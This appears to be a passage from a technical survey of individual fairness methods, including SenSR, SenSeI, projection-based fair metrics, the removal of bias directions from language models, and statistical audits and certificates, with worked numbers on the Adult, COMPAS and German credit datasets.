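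On COMPAS, BuDRO reached perfect consistency for both gender and race, and reduced the root-mean-square gender gap from .180 to .099. A neural network trained with SenSR had the same accuracy as BuDRO, with a gender consistency of .977 and a gender gap of .129. BuDRO's perfect scores are less impressive given how simple its model was. Its best settings used only 68 trees, each at most two splits deep, and a learning rate of 0.000015, so each tree changed the model very little. The finished model probably behaves much like one small tree, which is perfectly consistent if it never splits on gender or race.

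Projection's gender consistency of .873 on COMPAS is puzzling because, according to the appendix, the protected subspace includes the gender indicator. Projecting out that indicator would make the two copies of each defendant identical and guarantee a score of 1.000, as happened for race. The projected data in this experiment must therefore have kept some of the gender column, so the result shouldn't count as evidence against projecting out all three directions.

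### Penalising differences in output

SenSeI, or Sensitive Set Invariance, drops the comparison with the training label. It minimises

average loss + ρ × R

where R is the largest average difference in the model's outputs that the search can produce by moving people within a budget of fair distance. R does not depend on the labels, which brings it closer to the definition of Dwork and colleagues, and the number ρ sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. *SenSeI* tested the method on 400,000 short biographies, where the task is to predict a person's occupation from 28 options. Replacing "he" with "she" or the reverse left the prediction unchanged for 94.2 per cent of people after ordinary training and 97.7 per cent after SenSeI, with no loss of balanced accuracy. SenSR did almost equally well, at 97.6 per cent.

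On other tasks, fairness gains came with lower accuracy. In toxic comment detection, SenSeI raised the share of comments that got the same verdict under 50 different identity terms from 62 to 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for SenSR, but balanced accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.1 per cent. On Adult, with a strong penalty of ρ = 40, SenSeI had a spouse consistency of .945 and a gender gap of only .043, but its balanced accuracy was 76.8 per cent, two points below SenSR. Pronouns probably add little to what the rest of a biography shows about someone's job, whereas the columns in Adult that differ between men and women also help to predict income.

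SenSTIR applies the same kind of penalty to rankings, such as a list of job candidates. It measures the distance between two lists by matching the people in one with those in the other so that the average fair distance between matched people is as small as possible. The penalty discourages the model from scoring similar lists differently. *Individually Fair Ranking* tested SenSTIR on lists of ten applicants from the German credit dataset, using linear scores and a metric built to ignore age. The researchers flipped every applicant's recorded gender and checked whether the order changed. With a strong enough penalty, SenSTIR's order stayed exactly the same. Projection made the rankings less stable than ordinary training did, perhaps because a model without age information relies more on gender.

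The linear case helps to explain this result. Both methods push the weights into the residual space, so the difference between them is the penalty on sensitivity. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change the ranking, so SenSTIR must have reduced the weight on gender more than the other weights. This can happen if gender contributes little to the quality of the ranking, because reducing its weight then lowers that quality the least. There is no reason to expect the same result for an attribute that is useful for the task.

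Zhao and Ng combine projection with a penalty. After projecting the data, they compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for neighbours within a distance threshold, giving closer neighbours more weight. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two. They argue that limiting the prediction gap for every pair lets a few difficult pairs distort the whole model. Their method also identifies individuals who get unusual predictions.

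However, positive and negative gaps can cancel when averaged. A person with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours with predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 receives no penalty, even though both neighbours' predictions differ from theirs by 0.3. A person with no neighbours also receives no penalty, whatever their prediction. Zhao and Ng acknowledge both problems and recommend reporting how many people have neighbours.

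Other recent work uses these methods and measures for narrower purposes. Olson and colleagues used SenSeI to train networks with their learned metrics. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) uses consistency to compare methods for group fairness, and its own method scores highest. But its test alters only the protected column, so any model that drops that column would get a perfect score. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) compares only training methods that provide some formal guarantee of individual fairness.

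### Removing directions inside language models

On tables of personal records, removing directions and then training as usual left models fairly sensitive to the difference between husbands and wives. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that removing directions can work much better when no training follows. They gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to invite the person for an interview. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

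In a simple version of the task, the prompts seemed to be enough, and the four open models showed racial differences of less than 2 per cent. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. The models consistently favoured black candidates over white candidates and women over men. When the models wrote out their reasoning, neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any mention of race or gender.

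Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a text. For race and for gender, they took the difference between the average activations for the two groups, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a vector u of length 1. While the model runs, the edit replaces each activation v with

v − (u · v − b) u

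where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Every activation then has the same value b along that direction. If we subtract one edited activation from another, b cancels, and what remains is the difference with u projected out, just as in the fair metric.

The midpoint matters because zero may be far from the values the model normally encounters. Setting the value to zero worked for two of the models but damaged the Gemma-3 models so severely that they could not give valid answers.

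The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 per cent in most cases and below 2.5 per cent in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are black. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, so they seem to capture something more general than a list of names. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, the larger Gemma-3 model's by 1.1 and the smaller one's by 3.7.

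These numbers cannot be compared directly with the consistency scores on Adult, because a difference in interview rates is a group average. If 5 per cent of résumés succeed only with a black name and another 5 per cent only with a white name, the difference is zero, although the name changes the outcome for 10 per cent of résumés. The study covered only two races and two genders. The edit also requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually do not have.

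The result may be better mainly because the language models were already trained. A model that trains on projected records can learn to use whatever traces of gender remain, and the results on Adult suggest that this happens. An edited language model keeps its old parameters, so it can't adapt in this way. Some traces probably remain, since dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the exact difference between the group averages. A company that then trained the edited model on its own past hiring decisions could therefore bring back some of the bias.

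## Testing the metric and the model

A modeler should test a fair metric before training anything with it, because a model can satisfy individual fairness perfectly under a bad metric. The tests need people whose data wasn't used to fit the metric, so it helps to split the data into three parts, one for fitting the metric, one for training the test models and one for scoring them.

### Predicting the protected attribute from the residual features

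One can project the second and third parts of the data, train a model, called a probe, on the second part to predict gender, and measure its balanced accuracy on the third. One linear probe and two or three nonlinear ones, such as boosted trees and a small neural network, are a reasonable minimum, since one kind of nonlinear classifier can fail where another succeeds.

A probe that has found nothing is guessing, and with 500 women and 500 men in the third part, it will score between 47 and 53 per cent about 95 times in 100. With 200 people, the size of the German credit test sets, the range is 43 to 57 per cent. With either sample size, a score of 65 per cent means that the metric leaks. If a linear probe succeeds, the group averages still differ, and adding the mean difference to the protected subspace should help. If only nonlinear probes succeed, the modeler should find out which columns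 they rely on. A leak through what remains of "husband" and "wife" is a fault in the metric, but the lender may be entitled to use occupation.

Every protected attribute needs its own probes, including attributes without a proxy direction. The Adult metric has no proxy direction for race, so I expect it to do worst on race probes.

### Reading the nearest and farthest pairs

People should also review some pairs by hand, because probes do not show whether the distances make sense. The 45,222 people in Adult form about a billion pairs, so reviewers have to choose which to look at. The most informative close pairs have a small fair distance but a large ordinary one, because the projection changed those distances the most. The most informative distant pairs match on everything the decision should depend on. The farthest pairs are less useful because most will involve someone with very large capital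 gains. Reviewers should judge whether two people are comparable before they see the distance.

The proxy (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 2) from the six-feature example would fail this check in two ways. It puts a husband at distance 0 from a wife who works 24 fewer hours a week, and it puts a couple with identical hours and schooling further apart than two men whose schooling differs by one standard deviation.

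Small errors in the records can also change a person's list of nearest neighbours. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, studies audits that compare each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours. If the errors move everybody by at most ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε, because both can move. A person's list therefore keeps the same members if the nearest outsider is more than 4ε further away than the farthest neighbour. In tests on three data sets with a fixed model and ten neighbours, the lists changed most on COMPAS, where these gaps were smallest. The audit's verdict changed with them, although the model's predictions did not.

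Maity used ordinary Euclidean distance. Projection makes ties in distance more common, and a tie between a neighbour and someone outside the group leaves no gap between them. Including everyone within a chosen distance avoids breaking ties arbitrarily, though people near that limit can still move in or out. Averaging over the neighbours also helps, since the median and the trimmed mean (which drops extreme values) varied less in the experiments than the result for the worst neighbour.

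### Refitting the metric on resampled data

Next, draw a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Refit the proxies on the new data set, repeat both steps perhaps 100 times, and compare the resulting subspaces.

With a single proxy, two refits can be compared by the angle between their proxy directions. If one refit gives (2, −2, 0, 1) for husband, wife, education and hours, and another gives (2, −2, 0.5, 1), the angle is 9.5 degrees. With several directions, the comparison uses a QR factorisation of each set. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the resulting matrices, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. If the largest angle is θ, the two metrics' squared distances differ by at most sin θ times the squared ordinary distance, or 16 per cent of it in the example above. Indicator directions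 are the same in every refit, so they contribute angles of 0 whether or not the proxies change.

The worst case may not correspond to any real pair. In this example, the husband-wife distance rises only from 0.47 to 0.52, and the distance for a one-standard-deviation difference in education falls from 1.00 to 0.99. The modeler should also check how much the distances between the reviewed pairs vary across refits. Large variation usually means that there are too few people for the number of columns, that several columns overlap, or that the other columns barely predict the attribute. Even if the distances barely change, the metric may still be wrong, because any bias in the original sample affects every refit.

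### Testing on a proxy left out of the fit

A metric should also reduce differences associated with proxies that the modeler did not use. Yurochkin and colleagues treat spouse consistency as evidence of this, because "husband" and "wife" are not among the protected directions. But both columns have large weights in the regression that produced the gender proxy, so they are not unused proxies.

Leaving a column out of the regression and then measuring distances along it does not work either. The column's coefficient is then 0, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the metric is bound to fail the test. The test needs a proxy that is not in the table. Suppose a lender knows who has taken parental leave but does not use this as a feature. On average, people who have taken it differ from the rest by (−0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.6) in husband, wife, education and hours. Projecting out (2, −2, 0, 1) leaves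 (0.1, −0.1, 0, −0.4), a third of the original squared length, so the metric ignores much of the difference. Removing a random direction from four columns would leave three quarters on average, so a share close to that would mean the metric does no better than chance on this proxy.

Word embeddings are easier to test because every word uses the same 300 features. The modeler can fit the metric on some names and test it on others, or on a different kind of word, as in the test with the Italian and Mexican food sentences. A metric shows fairness overfitting if it works only on the names used to fit it.

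### Why the model needs a different test

Testing a model with the metric used to train it can show that training worked, but it can't reveal an error in the metric. Suppose a modeler projects out education by mistake. The trained model treats a school dropout and a professor identically, and it passes a fairness test that uses the same metric.

In *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, Vargo and colleagues avoided the metric partly for this reason and partly to see whether its effects extend beyond the directions it removes. They had only an approximate metric for finding comparable people, so they couldn't be certain that any two real people were comparable. Instead, they compared altered copies of the same person, such as one listed as a husband and the other as a wife.

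Some altered copies, such as the unmarried women turned into "husbands", describe people who could not exist. The training data contain no such records, so a model's prediction for them may depend on how it extrapolates rather than on how it treats real couples. It would be better to change gender and relationship together, and only for married people.

Even if an altered record is possible, it may be the wrong comparison. In a footnote, Vargo and colleagues themselves doubt whether flipping gender and keeping everything else the same produces an equivalent person of the other gender. In the earlier causal example, a woman who works 34 hours has a male twin who works 42. Flipping only her gender would leave the hours at 34, so a model could pass the consistency test and still treat her and her twin differently.

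Consistency also does not measure any change in score that stays on one side of the cut-off. If an applicant's chance of approval falls from 90 to 55 per cent when "husband" becomes "wife", the predicted class stays the same. The average change in score would reflect this drop. Reporting how many people gain and how many lose from each alteration is also useful.

### A statistical test for unfair treatment

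Altered copies test only the changes somebody thought of. *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, by Subha Maity and colleagues (2021), instead searches for damaging changes and tests whether their effect is larger than chance could explain. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is

average of [loss at the altered record / loss at the original record] ≤ 1.25

The limit adapts the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Inverting that ratio gives 1.25, so the loss may grow by at most a quarter.

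To build each altered record, the auditor starts from a person's features x₀ and true label y, and takes many small steps in the direction in which

loss(x, y) − λ d(x, x₀)²

rises fastest. SenSR's search has the same objective, but here the auditor fixes λ, the step size and the number of steps in advance. On Adult, these were 50, 0.01 and 500. The search may stop before it reaches the worst record, so it can miss some unfairness. But a fixed procedure gives every auditor the same altered records, and the statistical theory applies without assuming that the search has found the maximum.

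Let S be the average of the n ratios and V their standard deviation. The test statistic is

T = S − 1.645 V / √n

and the auditor rejects the model if T exceeds 1.25. In large samples, this rejects a model that satisfies the null hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the average ratio is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 3. With 9,000 people, T is 1.35 and the model fails. With 400 people, T is 1.15 and the same model passes, so passing means little when the sample is small.

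The ratio can exaggerate harmless changes. If the probability of the correct label falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the loss grows tenfold even though the model's decision stays the same. A second version of the test avoids this by dividing the model's error rate on the altered records by its error rate on the originals.

The table gives the average T over ten random splits and the number of splits in which the test rejected the model. "Reductions" is a group fairness method that trains a model with error rates constrained to be nearly equal across groups.

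| Method | Adult, loss ratio | Adult, error ratio | COMPAS, loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.68 (10 of 10) | 2.26 (10 of 10) | 2.39 (10 of 10) |
| Projection | 1.66 (9 of 10) | 1.80 (8 of 10) | 1.16 (2 of 10) |
| Reductions | 5.71 (10 of 10) | 3.28 (10 of 10) | 1.76 (10 of 10) |
| SenSR | 1.02 (0 of 10) | 1.08 (0 of 10) | 1.10 (0 of 10) |

Projection did much better than ordinary training but still failed most of the time on Adult. Reductions made individual fairness worse there, although it had the smallest gaps between groups.

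Projection's failures probably reflect the metric as much as the model. A projected model ignores its own protected subspace completely, but the auditor fits a slightly different one to the test data. The model can still respond to changes along the auditor's subspace, and the search can move along it without adding any distance under the metric.

A linear model shows how much this matters. Take a person whose correct label has a probability of 80 per cent, and suppose the test's protected direction is tilted slightly towards the model's weights. Counting only the free moves and using the Adult settings, I get these loss ratios:

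| Length of the weight vector | Tilt of 5 degrees | Tilt of 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The two refits above differed by about 10 degrees. A tilt of that size is enough to make a projected model with large weights fail the test, but it barely affects one with small weights. SenSR encourages small weights, which may be why it passes every time. In a simulation by Subha Maity and colleagues, rotating the ignored direction by 5 or 10 degrees likewise led the test to reject some models with large weights on the legitimate feature.

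The test behind SenSR's perfect record is also less independent of its training than it looks. The test's metric was built from different people's data but by the same method, so any mistake in the method affects both training and testing. On Adult, SenSR had the lowest balanced accuracy, at 76.5 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent for projection.

The test needs the model's gradients, so it suits a company's own auditors better than outsiders, and it doesn't work for decision trees. Taking more steps gives the search a better chance of exposing an unfair model, but the paper's bound on the effect of an error in the metric grows exponentially with the length of the search. With the Adult settings, the bound includes a factor of at least about e⁵⁰⁰. It shows that the effect disappears as the metric becomes exact, but it is too large to be useful for a real metric.

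Olson and colleagues used the same kind of ratio when they found their models almost equally fair under the learned and the true metric. However, five of the ten ratios in their main results are slightly below 1, which should not happen if the search raises the loss that the ratio measures. The search may have found very little under either metric. If so, the close agreement is weak evidence that the learned metric is good enough.

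### How an error in the metric weakens a guarantee

Yurochkin and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the worst average loss computed from a sample with an estimated metric and the one for the whole population under the true metric. Most of its terms shrink as the sample grows. The term for the error in the metric does not:

L × δ × D² / √ε

- L is the most that the loss can change per unit of fair distance. It is not the L in the individual fairness condition and may be much larger.
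- δ measures the error in the metric. The true and estimated squared distances between two people never differ by more than δD².
- D is the largest distance between any two people.
- ε is the search's budget, the average squared distance by which it may move people.

The term comes from the penalty λ that the search places on distance. An error of δD² in a squared distance changes the search's objective by at most λδD², and the proof shows that λ never needs to exceed L/√ε. A smaller budget means a larger penalty, so the same error in the metric changes the objective more.

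Suppose L = 1, D = 3 and δ = 0.01. The term is 0.28 with a budget of 0.1, and 2.8 with a budget of 0.001, which SenSR used on Adult. A model that gives everybody a probability of 50 per cent has an average loss of 0.69, so a guarantee with an error of 2.8 is useless. Even a δ of 0.01 is optimistic. If D measures ordinary distance, that δ corresponds to an angle of about half a degree between the true and estimated subspaces, far less than the 9.5 degrees between the two refits. Yurochkin and colleagues call the step that produces this term crude and say that further assumptions would sharpen it.

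The assumption about L is a more serious problem for a projection metric. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance, it can't change at all between two people at distance 0. A model that puts any weight on the gender column breaks this assumption however large L is, so the bound does not apply to the models that most need testing. Giving gender a very small weight in the metric would restore the assumption, but L would be large. If switching gender changes the loss by 0.3 and the metric puts the two records 0.01 apart, L is at least 30.

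### What a certificate certifies

The bound leads to what Yurochkin and colleagues call a certificate of individual fairness, which is the worst average loss the search can cause within its budget minus the ordinary average loss. If this gap is 0.02 on a sample, the gap for the population is about 0.02, give or take twice the error the bound allows.

The certificate concerns an average, so a gap of 0.02 could mean that everyone's loss can rise by 0.02, or that one person in 100 can go from a 90 per cent chance of the right label to a 12 per cent chance. The certificate also assumes that the metric is correct, apart from the allowance for error.

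A certificate also requires finding the largest gap. For a neural network, the search may stop early and underestimate it. Vargo and colleagues avoid this for boosted trees by searching a finite set of people, where a computer can find the worst match exactly. But that certificate covers the wider population only if the data include every kind of person, which is least likely for small minorities.

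Rothblum and Yona proved that perfect individual fairness on a sample does not generally carry over to the population, but that an approximate version does. It allows a small share α of random pairs to violate the condition and adds a small tolerance γ:

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y) + γ

where h is the predicted probability. An auditor can estimate the share of violations by dividing a sample into separate pairs, so that each person appears only once and the pairs are independent. This requires only predictions and distances, so it works for any model.

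The approximate version does not protect individuals or very small groups. If α is 1 per cent and a group makes up 0.4 per cent of the population, only about 0.8 per cent of random pairs include one of its members, so a model could treat all of them unfairly and still pass. With standardised columns, most random pairs are also more than 1 apart, and at that distance the condition allows any difference in probability, so the auditor would have to rescale the distances or deliberately sample close pairs.

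All these methods can miss violations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes auditing, which looks for a pair that violates fairness, from verification, which proves that no such pair exists within a stated range of inputs. Some verification methods instead bound the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour is treated unfairly, even if the population shifts somewhat. *Correct-By-Construction* builds the guarantee into neural network training.

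A logistic regression model can be verified without searching through pairs of people. When its weight vector lies in the residual space, the vector's length limits how much predictions can differ between two people a given distance apart. If the length is 2, the predictions for two applicants who are 0.1 apart differ by at most five percentage points. This limit holds for every pair of applicants, but only under the metric that defines the residual space.
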